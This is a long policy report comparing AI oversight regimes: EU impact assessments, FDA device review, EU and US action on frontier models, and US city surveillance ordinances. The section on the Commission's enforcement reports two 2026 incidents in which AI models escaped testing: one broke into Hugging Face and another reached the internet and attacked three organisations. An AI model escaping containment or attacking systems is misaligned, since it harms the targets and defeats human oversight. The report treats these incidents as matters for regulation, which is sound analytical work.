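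The necessity and proportionality step is the closest EU law comes to making a deployer weigh anything in writing. The office has to assess whether it needs to use people's data in this way for its purpose, and whether the intrusion is proportionate. A proper DPIA would have to consider investigating the top 250 applicants instead of 500, which would spare 230 honest people and miss 20 frauds. However, the office also writes the purpose, and its choice of wording can go a long way towards justifying the larger system. It needs all 500 investigations to "find as much fraud as possible", but only 250 to "find most fraud".

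The duty to seek affected people's views has a similar weakness. An organisation has to ask them or their representatives only "where appropriate", and it can put commercial interests, public interests or security first. The welfare office could say that discussing the model with claimants would teach fraudsters how to beat it. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities tells organisations to write down why they didn't consult, which at least gives others a reason they can later challenge. For FRIAs, recital 96 in the Act's preamble only suggests involving stakeholders. *Proposing PaFRIA* tries to fill the gap with a participatory procedure that deployers could follow.

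Prior consultation is the part of the GDPR that most resembles a permit. If a high risk remains after safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks, or up to fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice. It can also use its ordinary powers, including a ban, to stop the project before it begins.

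The organisation itself decides whether a high risk remains. Many calculate a risk score by multiplying severity by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 4. Suppose the welfare office rates the severity of a wrongful investigation as 3 and treats any score of 8 or more as high. The model would lead to wrongful investigations of about 4% of honest applicants. If the office rates that likelihood as 2, the score is 6 and it can start using the model. If it chooses 3, the score is 9 and the regulator gets involved for up to fourteen weeks. Nobody reviews the choice between 2 and 3 unless something later goes wrong. Regulators also get the wrong cases, because they hear from cautious organisations but not from careless ones that never find a high risk.

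Consultation with data protection authorities seems to be rare, but the number of cases is hard to interpret. Ten consultations a year might come from 500 data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) or from 50,000, and nobody knows the total because organisations don't have to file them. Even if the total were known, a low rate could mean either that safeguards work or that organisations have learned to avoid risk scores that require consultation. The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is better on this point because the deployer has to notify the market surveillance authority of the results, whatever they are. An authority could compare how ten welfare offices described the same software and question the one that found no risks.

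### Cross-referring to the DPIA

The original Article 27 said that a FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same requirements. Under the Omnibus, the deployer may cite or copy the relevant sections of the DPIA in its FRIA, and the template must allow for this where relevant. The deployer must still complete a FRIA and can rely on the DPIA only for the parts it covers.

EDRi welcomes the survival of the FRIA but fears that deployers will claim their DPIA covers everything. It argues that most organisations focus on data security in their DPIAs, and that some harm doesn't come from personal data. For the fraud model, a typical DPIA might explain that the office encrypts bank statements and deletes them after a year. That is useful, but it doesn't address the rent. If the FRIA's section on harm only refers to that DPIA, it will still look complete. Article 27 requires the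 deployer to submit only the filled-out template, so an official may have to ask for the DPIA to follow the reference.

Combining the two documents can also make the assessment broader. The Catalan network DPD en xarxa's 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* puts both into one form, whose DPIA part has headings for necessity and proportionality and for the opinion of the people whose data the organisation uses. A deployer that fills it in properly will do some weighing and consulting that the FRIA alone would not have required.

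### The Dutch trial

The Netherlands had a rights assessment for algorithms before the AI Act existed. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry in 2021, the year after a Dutch court stopped the government's welfare fraud system SyRI. FRAIA guides a discussion among the people involved in a project, such as the manager, the data scientist, the lawyer and the staff who will use the results. It covers why they want the algorithm, what data and model it uses, and how they will act on its output.

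The last part covers rights and goes well beyond Article 27. The team identifies which rights the algorithm affects and how seriously. It then considers whether the algorithm will achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the aim is important enough to justify the interference. By the end, the team has either made the judgment in writing or realized that it can't.

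Dutch public bodies later applied FRAIA to 15 algorithms, and the Utrecht researchers published the lessons as *FRAIA in action*. The number of projects that changed course or stopped needs checking against their report. The number stopped would be hard to interpret. Even if the assessment caught every project that deserved to be stopped, a trial of 15 would find none about 46% of the time if one project in twenty deserved it (0.95 to the power of 15), and about 21% of the time if one in ten did. Changes to the projects are better evidence, provided somebody records the plan before and after the discussion. The public bodies also had researchers interested in the method, and an ordinary welfare office filling in the EU template in 2028 won't.

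### Two objections

Civil-society groups object that deployers assess their own systems. CECU describes the procedural safeguards in Article 27 as minimal, which seems fair. Canadian departments also assess their own systems, but the riskier ones need an outside reviewer and the approval of the department's head, and Article 27 requires neither.

The usual argument for letting deployers assess their own systems is that nobody else has the knowledge. A regulator doesn't know that a welfare office freezes payments or how rushed its clerks are. This is a good reason for the office to write the description in its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but a much weaker reason for it to also weigh the benefits against the harms and approve the system. Article 27 of the AI Act regulates the description and lets the office weigh and approve however it likes. Requiring an outside authority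 to sign every FRIA would fix that, but it would delay harmless systems while the authority worked through a queue. Requiring a signature only on FRIAs that report a large gap between groups would shorten the queue, though it would also give offices a reason not to measure the gap.

Businesses, by contrast, complain that they will have to write the same thing several times. A bank with a new credit model may already have a DPIA, the developer's risk documents and its own tests of the model for the banking regulator. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that several organisations asked the Commission to clarify how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. Small companies mostly asked for guidance and simpler compliance, and cared less about changing the law. The template and the cross-references are a reasonable answer to these concerns.

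The Commission's figures suggest that the FRIA was never a big part of the burden. It estimated that its proposal would save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, including €222.75 million from relaxing the duty to train staff in AI, up to €204 million from the delay, and €2.5 million from lighter rules for medium-sized companies. These add up to €429.25 million, which leaves very little for anything else, though the savings from the delay include some FRIAs that deployers won't have to write yet.

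The cost of a FRIA per person also depends on how many people the system affects. Suppose a FRIA takes 60 hours of staff time at €60 an hour, or €3,600. For the welfare office, with 10,000 applicants, that is 36 cents each, which hardly seems excessive when 400 honest people are about to be investigated. For a small health insurer that uses AI to price policies for 200 customers, it is €18 each, and the insurer has a fair complaint. A short form for small deployers would serve it better than permission to reuse a DPIA about encryption.

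## Regulators permit, restrict or withdraw systems

A European welfare office can assess its own fraud model, notify the authority, and start using the model the next day. A company that wants to sell a new kind of brain implant in the United States must wait for a regulator's approval. When officials are unsure about a system, requiring permission keeps it out of use, while a power to stop systems already in use leaves it running.

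Delays in approving good systems and in stopping bad ones both cause losses. Suppose approval takes a year and the fraud model is a good one, worth €200,000 a year after subtracting its social costs. Waiting for approval loses €200,000. If the office can instead start at once, but the model is a bad one that loses €200,000 a year and the authority takes 18 months to find out and stop it, the loss is €300,000. If every model were like one of these two, and officials always reached the right answer in the end, requiring permission would do less damage only if more than 40% of models were bad. Few regulators know what the percentage is. Requiring permission also makes more sense when the harm could be a death rather than, say, a late benefit that an office can pay with interest. This is partly why governments require permission for implants and seldom for office software.

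### How the FDA weighs a medical device

The most developed example of permission is the regulation of medicines and medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For high-risk devices, the law requires the FDA to weigh "any probable benefit to health" against the probable risk of injury or illness. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains how its reviewers do that.

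The maker applies for premarket approval and has to supply the evidence. It submits laboratory tests, computer simulations, its proposed label claims and, where the device calls for them, clinical trials. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions don't count as evidence of safety. Purely theoretical effects count as neither benefits nor risks, so a company can't win approval by pointing to a cure its software might one day find.

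Reviewers assess the type, size, likelihood and duration of each benefit and harm. With diagnostic software, the harms include false alarms that lead to needless treatment and missed diseases that go untreated. Reviewers also consider how good the trial was, whether patients have an alternative, whether training or a narrower label would reduce the danger, and how much risk patients say they would accept.

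One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an implant for people with a severe chronic illness who have tried everything else. Out of 1,000 patients, about 750 would benefit substantially and about 10 would die from the surgery. Fewer than 3% would suffer other harm from the device. The trial followed patients for only a year, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The maker has data showing that most patients would take the risk. The FDA concludes that it would probably approve the implant if specially trained surgeons did the operation.

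No formula produces that answer, and another panel of doctors might refuse approval. But the reviewers fill in a standard worksheet, so the maker can see which factors counted, and in some cases the FDA publishes a summary. Someone who thinks ten deaths are too many can then see which step of the reasoning to dispute.

For a novel or especially risky device, the FDA can also consult an advisory panel of outside experts. At a public meeting, the panel questions the company and FDA staff, hears from patients, and votes on whether the device is safe, whether it works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA can decide against the panel's vote, but it then has to explain its decision to people who saw the experts disagree. The chief executive of an AI developer doesn't have to give the public an explanation after overruling an internal safety group.

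The FDA also has an easier question than the welfare office. The patient who may benefit from a treatment is also the one it may harm, and can refuse it, whereas the fraud model benefits taxpayers and harms honest applicants. The factors the FDA weighs are nearly all about health and don't include a radiologist's lost job, so it judges only part of what this report calls social costs.

### Most AI devices take a shorter route

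Very few AI devices go through that process. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of authorised AI devices from 1995 to June 2026. The review times below are medians from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers the 952 devices on the list up to 2024.

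| Route | AI authorisations | What the maker has to show | Median review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 (96.2%) | The device is equivalent to one already on the market | 134 days |
| De Novo | 40 (2.5%) | The benefits of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device outweigh its risks | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | 21 (1.3%) | The benefits of a high-risk device outweigh its risks | 349 days |

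A device is equivalent if it has the same intended use as the older one and any differences in technology raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. This avoids repeated work. If the FDA has approved one program that spots irregular heartbeats, it needn't start from nothing with the next. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo decisions opened categories that makers later used for 181 clearances, so each weighing of benefits against risks served about eight later devices on average.

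Small differences can add up. Suppose the first program in a chain finds 90 tumours in every 100, and a successor that finds two fewer still counts as equivalent. The fifth successor could find only 80 without a reviewer ever asking whether 80 was good enough. The test allows this decline, but it isn't typical, because newer versions are often better than old ones and the FDA can reject one that is plainly worse. Some comparisons do look stretched. According to *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of devices for intensive care, the makers of three products compared them with older ones meant for different conditions, parts of the body and kinds of scan.

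There is little public evidence about the results. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's summaries for 691 AI devices. Six summaries reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes such as survival. About 28% reported the results of a safety assessment and 9% a check for bias. From 2021, the share reporting a bias check rose from 2.5% to 19%, but the share reporting a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%. FDA staff may have seen evidence that the summaries left out, so these figures are a better measure of what the public can check than of what the agency knew.

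Lin and colleagues also found 113 recalls, affecting 40 devices, and 489 reports of adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death. Those are small numbers for 691 devices, but some harm probably goes unreported. A doctor who misses a tumour because the software didn't mark it will probably never know.

### Notified bodies

In the EU, makers of many products need a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has authorised to check products against EU rules. Makers of medical devices above the lowest risk class generally need one, including when the device uses AI.

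Of the eight areas of high-risk use in the EU's AI Act, only biometrics can require a check by a notified body, an independent certifier. Developers in the other seven certify their own systems. When police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside check, the market surveillance authority does it instead.

A notified body examines the technical file and the developer's quality management, and can run its own tests. It can refuse a certificate or suspend one later, and a certificate for a listed use lasts at most four years. It checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, not whether society is better off with it. It comes closest to that judgment when it reviews the developer's claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

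The developer chooses and pays the notified body. The law requires notified bodies to be independent of the companies they check, but they still compete for those companies' business. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. PIP deceived its auditors, so the scandal doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland favoured a paying client, but it does show how little a check of paperwork and procedures reveals when the company is lying.

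### Stopping a system that follows the rules

Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights, a national authority must require the company responsible to remove the risk, and can set a deadline.

Suppose the fraud model's developer has certified it properly and the welfare office has completed its assessment. The authority then learns that the model wrongly flags 15% of one ethnic group and 1.25% of everyone else. It consults the national equality body, finds a risk to fundamental rights and orders a fix. The developer has to correct the model for every customer in the EU. The authority also has to tell the European Commission, which decides whether the order was justified and can propose a different measure.

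This power comes closer than any other in the Act to letting a public body reopen the judgment. The Act takes the term "presenting a risk" from EU product law, where it means danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. An official can hardly decide what is reasonable for a fraud detector without considering how much fraud it detects, but nothing tells the official how much weight to give that benefit. A developer that loses will probably argue that a compliant product must be reasonable, and an authority with a small legal budget may not want to contest that in court.

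The duties for listed uses begin in December 2027, so nobody knows yet how readily authorities will use Article 82. Authorities must also learn of a problem before they can act. New York City has relied on complaints to enforce its rules on hiring software and has received very few.

### The Commission and the largest models

The European Commission itself regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as a sequence. The office can demand documents (Article 91). If those are not enough, it can test the model, bring in independent experts and ask for access to the source code (Article 92). It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, restrict, withdraw or recall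 the model (Article 93). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing to answer a request is itself an offence.

A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. That could produce a remedy years sooner than a lawsuit, or it could let a company set its own penalty. The Commission has said it prefers technical dialogues with developers but may use its formal powers where those aren't enough.

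None of these steps includes a comparison of benefits and social costs. The office checks whether the developer has met its duties and whether the model poses a serious "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons, loss of control or threats to fundamental rights. Before ordering a recall, the Commission will have to consider what businesses would lose, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate, but it has not published how it would do that.

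The first cases concern two escapes in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, and a Claude model reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

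On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the Commission spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. So the Commission hasn't formally accused OpenAI or Anthropic of wrongdoing.

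The Commission may not be able to act, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this covers both incidents. The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase doesn't clearly describe a model that breaks out of a laboratory test. People familiar with the cases told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, since Hugging Face suffered the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. If that argument fails, the Commission's strongest powers won't help either, because it can't recall a model that hasn't been sold.

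### Washington decides without a stated test

In June 2026 the US government restricted models from two companies without publishing the test it had applied. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly block a permit system because the order did not rest on a statute that could support one.

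Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may sell abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. Anthropic probably withdrew the model for everyone because a company with millions of users can't easily check their nationalities. It restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

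Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. The company accepted this process, but RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk intelligence firm, quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

The administration's worry was serious, because both restrictions concerned models that might help people break into computer systems. But it never published how dangerous a model has to be before it is restricted, or how it counted the loss to people who were using the models to write software or defend their own networks. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to make it public. The Information reported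 in November that they were still refusing to release information about it.

Critics who usually disagree about regulation described the result in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology companies' freedom to build, called it an involuntary preapproval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "arbitrary" and raised the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for refusing some military uses of Claude. That suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss because the government did not publish a threshold that anyone could apply to rivals' models.

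Officials have a fair reason to keep test results secret if a detailed explanation would tell attackers what the model can do. But this is a poor reason to hide the criteria for their decisions, because courts and legislatures have long handled classified evidence under public rules.

### Signs of capture

A regulator that depends on companies for information may come to share their views, which is a form of regulatory capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how capture happens. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. The study collected informed opinions and didn't measure how often influence changed a decision.

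Technical standards also influence these decisions, though less visibly. A developer that follows the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the AI Act requirements they cover. If the risk management standard is vague about when a remaining risk is acceptable, the developer can be vague too. A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC does most of the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

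That doesn't prove that companies dictated the text. They employ many of the people who understand the subject, and drafting takes years of mostly unpaid meetings, which a company can staff more easily than a tenants' association can. But companies can capture a committee without anyone behaving badly, if the people who would live with a loose standard are absent when members discuss its wording.

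The lobbying over the Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules, is easier to trace. EDRi and its allies say the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" talks with industry, made little use of the Act's own advisory forum, and produced no solid impact assessment. They blame pressure from industry and the German government for the decision to move AI in machinery from the Act's main regime to separate rules for machines. They also object that the amendments extended lighter duties from small businesses to companies with up to 750 employees.

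EDRi was lobbying for the other side, so its account should be read with some caution. Industry also lost several fights, including attempts to remove the registration duty and the fundamental rights impact assessment. A proper study would compare each side's requests with the final text, clause by clause. Still, it is concerning that the Commission both proposed loosening the Act and polices the most powerful developers under it.

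Strict rules can also benefit large companies. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the free-market think tank AEI, warns that government licensing could protect established developers by keeping newcomers out. If a licence cost €5 million in tests and legal fees, a company with €10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with €10 million would spend half. A large developer that asks for licensing may be sincere about safety and may also expect the rules to limit its competition.

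### Staff, authorities and fines

Earlier in 2026, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that the unit supervising general-purpose models have at least 160 people by 2030. The office has since been recruiting, as Politis reported, but the companies it supervises compete for the same few specialists and pay far more.

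National authorities, which will supervise hiring tools and fraud models, are further behind. Each country had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. A year after that deadline, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warned that enforcement would depend on countries designating them properly and giving them enough resources. The Commission didn't announce how many countries had done so. A country without a working authority has nobody to use Article 82 on an applicant's behalf.

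By early December 2026, four months after gaining the power to do so, the Commission had not fined any developer of a general-purpose model. That is too soon to judge its enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At that pace, even if it opens proceedings over the summer's escapes this winter, it would not impose a fine until around the end of 2028, when the models involved will be long obsolete.

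The chance of a fine matters as much as the maximum. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it sees a 10% chance of the full penalty, breaking the rules costs it €60 million on average, which is less than a safety delay that would cost €100 million. At a 20% chance, the delay is cheaper. The Commission can raise that chance by hiring investigators, without any change in the law.

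The US government got what it wanted much faster. Within a month, and without a fine, Anthropic withdrew two models and OpenAI limited a third. The government could enforce its decisions but had little legitimacy. The Commission has a law that an elected parliament approved, and a published procedure that gives companies access to the file and a chance to reply in writing, but it has not yet made a decision.

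### Keeping companies at a distance

People who favour strong regulators answer that regulators can be designed to resist capture. The AI Act's Scientific Panel is a reasonable example. Its 60 independent experts serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time. No country may have more than three, and the Commission publishes each member's declaration of interests. The panel can warn the AI Office about a systemic risk, which can trigger an evaluation of the model, so the office isn't limited to what companies choose to tell it. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss the loss-of-control incidents.

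Some panel members work for organisations that test models for the developers. That is hard to avoid while so few people know how to do this testing, and a public declaration of interests at least lets outsiders give a member's advice less weight. The panel only advises, so its members would need to be willing to speak up if the Commission ignored a warning for political reasons.

Device makers pay fees to the FDA, which makes the agency somewhat dependent on them, but they can't choose a friendlier US regulator. A developer that needs a notified body, however, can choose which one certifies its system. Having a public authority assign certifiers at random and charge developers a flat fee would remove the certifier's reason to please the developer, though some developers would wait longer for a certifier who knows their field.

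Regulators also need sources of information that companies don't control. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints, and an employee who knows about a hidden test result may help it more than a hundred pages of documents. Paying for public-interest groups to attend standards meetings would cost little compared with the office's budget.

Each of these safeguards takes time, and the strongest models change quickly. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first users on 26 June 2026, and by 18 August it had reported that its next model might have crossed its own "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A review of GPT-5.6 as long as the FDA's median for high-risk devices would still have been under way in June 2027. A limited release during the review, like the one the US government arranged for GPT-5.6, could work better than a long ban or no check, if the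 government published the conditions for lifting the limits.

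## City councils vote on surveillance technology in the United States

In Oakland, Seattle, San Francisco, San Diego and several other US cities, elected councils vote in public on whether the benefits of police cameras and similar tools outweigh their social costs. Voters can remove council members, unlike the officials who run the FDA or the EU's AI Office. The cities' surveillance ordinances require a city department to get the council's approval before it acquires or uses surveillance technology, and to report on it every year afterwards.

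San Diego's experience shows why a council needs to approve how surveillance technology is used as well as its purchase. About ten years ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, which its Sustainability Department had pitched as a way to track traffic and free parking spaces. According to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reposted San Diego Union-Tribune article, the police took more than a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes, including a deadly shooting. Residents wanted to know who was watching them, and by late summer 2020 the whole system was off. In August 2022 the council passed an ordinance meant to prevent a repeat.

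### Oakland, from request to annual report

Oakland adopted its ordinance in May 2018. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires a department to notify the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission, a volunteer board, before it applies for a surveillance grant or invites bids. The commission has nine seats: one for each of the seven council districts, one for the mayor and one at-large. Two were vacant in November 2025, according to the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025). The commission hears why the department wants the equipment and can support the plan, object, suggest changes or do nothing.

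The department then writes two documents. The surveillance impact report describes the technology, where the city may use it, whether it could be "biased via algorithm", what it costs, which alternatives the department considered and how it has worked elsewhere. The use policy, which is legally enforceable, sets who may see the data, how long the city keeps it and which outside agencies can have it.

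The commission reviews both documents in public and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. It can't block a new system, and if it hasn't answered within 90 days, the department can go to the council anyway.

Residents can speak before the council votes. To approve the technology under section 9.64.030(2)(B), the council must first consider the commission's advice. It must then make three findings: the community's benefits from the technology "outweigh the costs", the plan protects residents' civil rights and freedoms, and nothing cheaper or less harmful to those rights would be as effective.

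Every year, the department reports how it used the technology, who it gave data to, what people complained about, how much the technology cost and whether it appears to have worked, based on crime statistics. The commission advises again, and the council must "re-visit" its weighing of costs and benefits. If the council sets aside its earlier decision, the city must stop using the technology. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, relies on a welfare office to notice that its own assessment is out of date.

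### What the benefits test leaves open

Oakland's test puts the burden of proof on the department, so a councillor who can't tell whether the benefits outweigh the costs should vote no. The 2024 US memo similarly required agencies to decide against using an AI system when they couldn't tell.

The ordinance doesn't define "costs". The impact report has a heading for fiscal cost, and the third finding mentions "economic cost" separately from the effect on civil rights, so a councillor could reasonably read "costs" as money. Another could also count the harm to a driver who stops visiting a clinic because a camera covers the car park. The two might vote differently without noticing that they had interpreted "costs" differently.

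The bigger gap is that none of the impact report's eleven required headings covers the proposed tool's expected benefits. The department must state the tool's purpose, give the costs and benefits of the alternatives it rejected, and summarise other cities' experience, with numbers if they are available. A police department could do all of this without predicting how many more crimes the tool would help it solve. The annual report must include evidence of effectiveness, but the department writes it only after the tool is in use.

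Small differences in wording also affect what a council can approve. Oakland's council can reject an alternative with less impact on rights if it isn't "as effective", while Berkeley Municipal Code (2018) rules out approval if a feasible alternative has "similar utility" and a lesser impact on rights. The fraud model described earlier could flag either 500 people and catch 100 frauds, or 250 people and catch 80. The smaller version isn't as effective, so it wouldn't block the larger one in Oakland, but Berkeley's council could decide that 80 was similar enough. Palo Alto Municipal Code is weaker than either, because it only requires that the council "shall assess whether" benefits outweigh costs. Read literally, that would let councillors decide that they don't and approve the system anyway.

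The 2021 amendments ban Oakland from using predictive policing software and software that recognises people at a distance by face, voice, gait or similar traits. The city doesn't weigh the benefits of these technologies against their costs. The bans are thresholds, like the Delaney Clause's ban on cancer-causing food additives, and a department couldn't use crime statistics to win an exemption.

On paper, Oakland's ordinance is unusually easy to enforce. Anyone can ask a court to order the city to comply. People the city surveils unlawfully can each claim at least $1,000 or $100 for every day of the violation, whichever is greater, and the city pays their legal fees if they win. If 1,000 drivers successfully sued over a 30-day breach, the city would owe them at least $3 million. In November 2025 the commission's former chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city over the police department's compliance,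 as Oakland North (2025) reported.

### Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego

All four cities have an advisory body whose advice does not bind the council. The cities differ more in who gives the advice and what goes unreviewed.

| | Who advises | Notable exemptions | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Nine volunteers, most representing districts | Emergencies, events of 10,000 or more people, police dispatch and case management systems | Anyone, with damages for people surveilled unlawfully |
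| Seattle | Seven people, at least five of them representing groups that have faced disproportionate surveillance | Police body cameras and cameras in police vehicles | People injured by a material violation, after giving notice |
| San Francisco | City officials | Sheriff and district attorney, if they certify that the rules would obstruct their work | Anyone, after giving the city 30 days to fix the problem |
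| San Diego | Nine unpaid members, at least six of them residents | Police on federal task forces, security cameras at public facilities, a police database | Residents, with a cap on legal fees |

Seattle's system seems best designed to find harm, because people who have lived with heavy policing will think of effects that a police analyst won't. San Francisco's officials probably know more about databases and contracts, but they work for the same government as the department they advise on.

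San Francisco's voters loosened the law in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance tool for a year before submitting a policy on it. By then officers will have built their routines around the tool, and the city's supervisors (its council members) will be deciding whether to take it away.

San Diego weakened its surveillance ordinance before it took effect. In 2022 the council voted 5–4 to exempt police officers working on federal task forces and to cap the legal fees that a successful plaintiff could recover, Voice of San Diego reported. San Diego Reader reported that the cap was $15,000 and that the police had requested the changes at the last minute. Under that cap, a plaintiff who wins a case requiring $150,000 of lawyers' time recovers a tenth of the fees, so few lawyers will want to take such cases. Three residents sued anyway in 2024, seeking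 damages and a court order (Irani, Hall and Wahlstrom, in *Verified Complaint for Damages and Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*).

The city amended the law further once it tried to apply it. It had given departments a year to get their existing tools approved, and they found more than 300 that needed review, according to StateScoop. By July 2023 none had reached the council, so it voted unanimously to extend the deadline to September 2026 and narrowed the definition of surveillance technology (KPBS (2023)). The following January the council voted 6–2 for further changes, over the objections of more than a dozen residents and privacy advocates at the meeting (KPBS (2024)). After a second vote, the changes exempted security cameras at public facilities and a police database that US border officials can also use, according to Courthouse News.

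Some of this was reasonable. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reported that by early 2024 only one technology, the police's network of cameras and licence plate readers, had been through the whole process, which took eight months. At that speed, reviewing 300 tools one after another would take 200 years. Giving a building's door camera the same review as a network that follows every car in the city leaves less time to review the network. But advocates pointed out that the city had also failed to produce a full list of its tools or fill a long-vacant seat on the board, and narrowing the law's definitions wouldn't fix either problem.

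### Councils overrule their boards

Licence plate readers photograph passing cars and use AI to turn the pictures into a searchable record of where each car has been. Flock Safety supplies many of the readers. Police value them for finding stolen cars and suspects, but opponents fear that immigration authorities and other outsiders will get access to the records.

In October 2025 Oakland's commission voted 4–2 against a police proposal for a new Flock contract. A council committee then split 2–2, Piedmont Exedra reported. In December the full council approved the contract 7–1 after four hours of discussion, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*. The two-year contract was worth about $2.2 million and would add 40 cameras to the roughly 300 already in use.

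The vote then had surprisingly little effect. In Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026), a writer who follows the council for the Oakland Observer explained that the city still hadn't signed the contract in August. Councils authorise officials to sign, and officials can simply not do it. The police had presented the additions as essential for reducing crime, but eight months later the city didn't have them, and the writer hadn't seen the council discuss the matter. The existing cameras kept running, possibly under an older agreement with the state's highway patrol. (That explanation is the writer's guess.)

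San Diego's council has twice approved plate readers against its board's advice. In 2023 the board recommended rejecting the plate reader policies, according to DSA San Diego, a group that campaigns against the cameras, but the council approved the readers 6–3. On 5 November 2025 the board advised the council to stop using them until the police made several changes. A week later the council's Public Safety Committee voted unanimously to disregard that advice, ABC 10 News reported, and in December the full council approved the readers 5–3 (Times of San Diego, 2025).

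The board still had some influence. On the day it recommended a halt, it also backed the revised use policy on condition of further changes (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Revised ALPR*, 2025). The police had spent months working with the board and had expanded audits, improved public reporting and tightened the rules on sharing data. An adviser without a veto can still improve a system if the department wants a comfortable majority on the council.

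Eleven months later the council reversed itself. In October 2026 one member withdrew support for the plate readers, and a committee voted to end the Flock contract. News then came out that the police had used plate readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Two more members, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, also withdrew their support. The council president moved up the annual review, which had been due in December, and on 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end police use of the readers. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras, and renewed its approval of dozens of other police technologies, as NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported.

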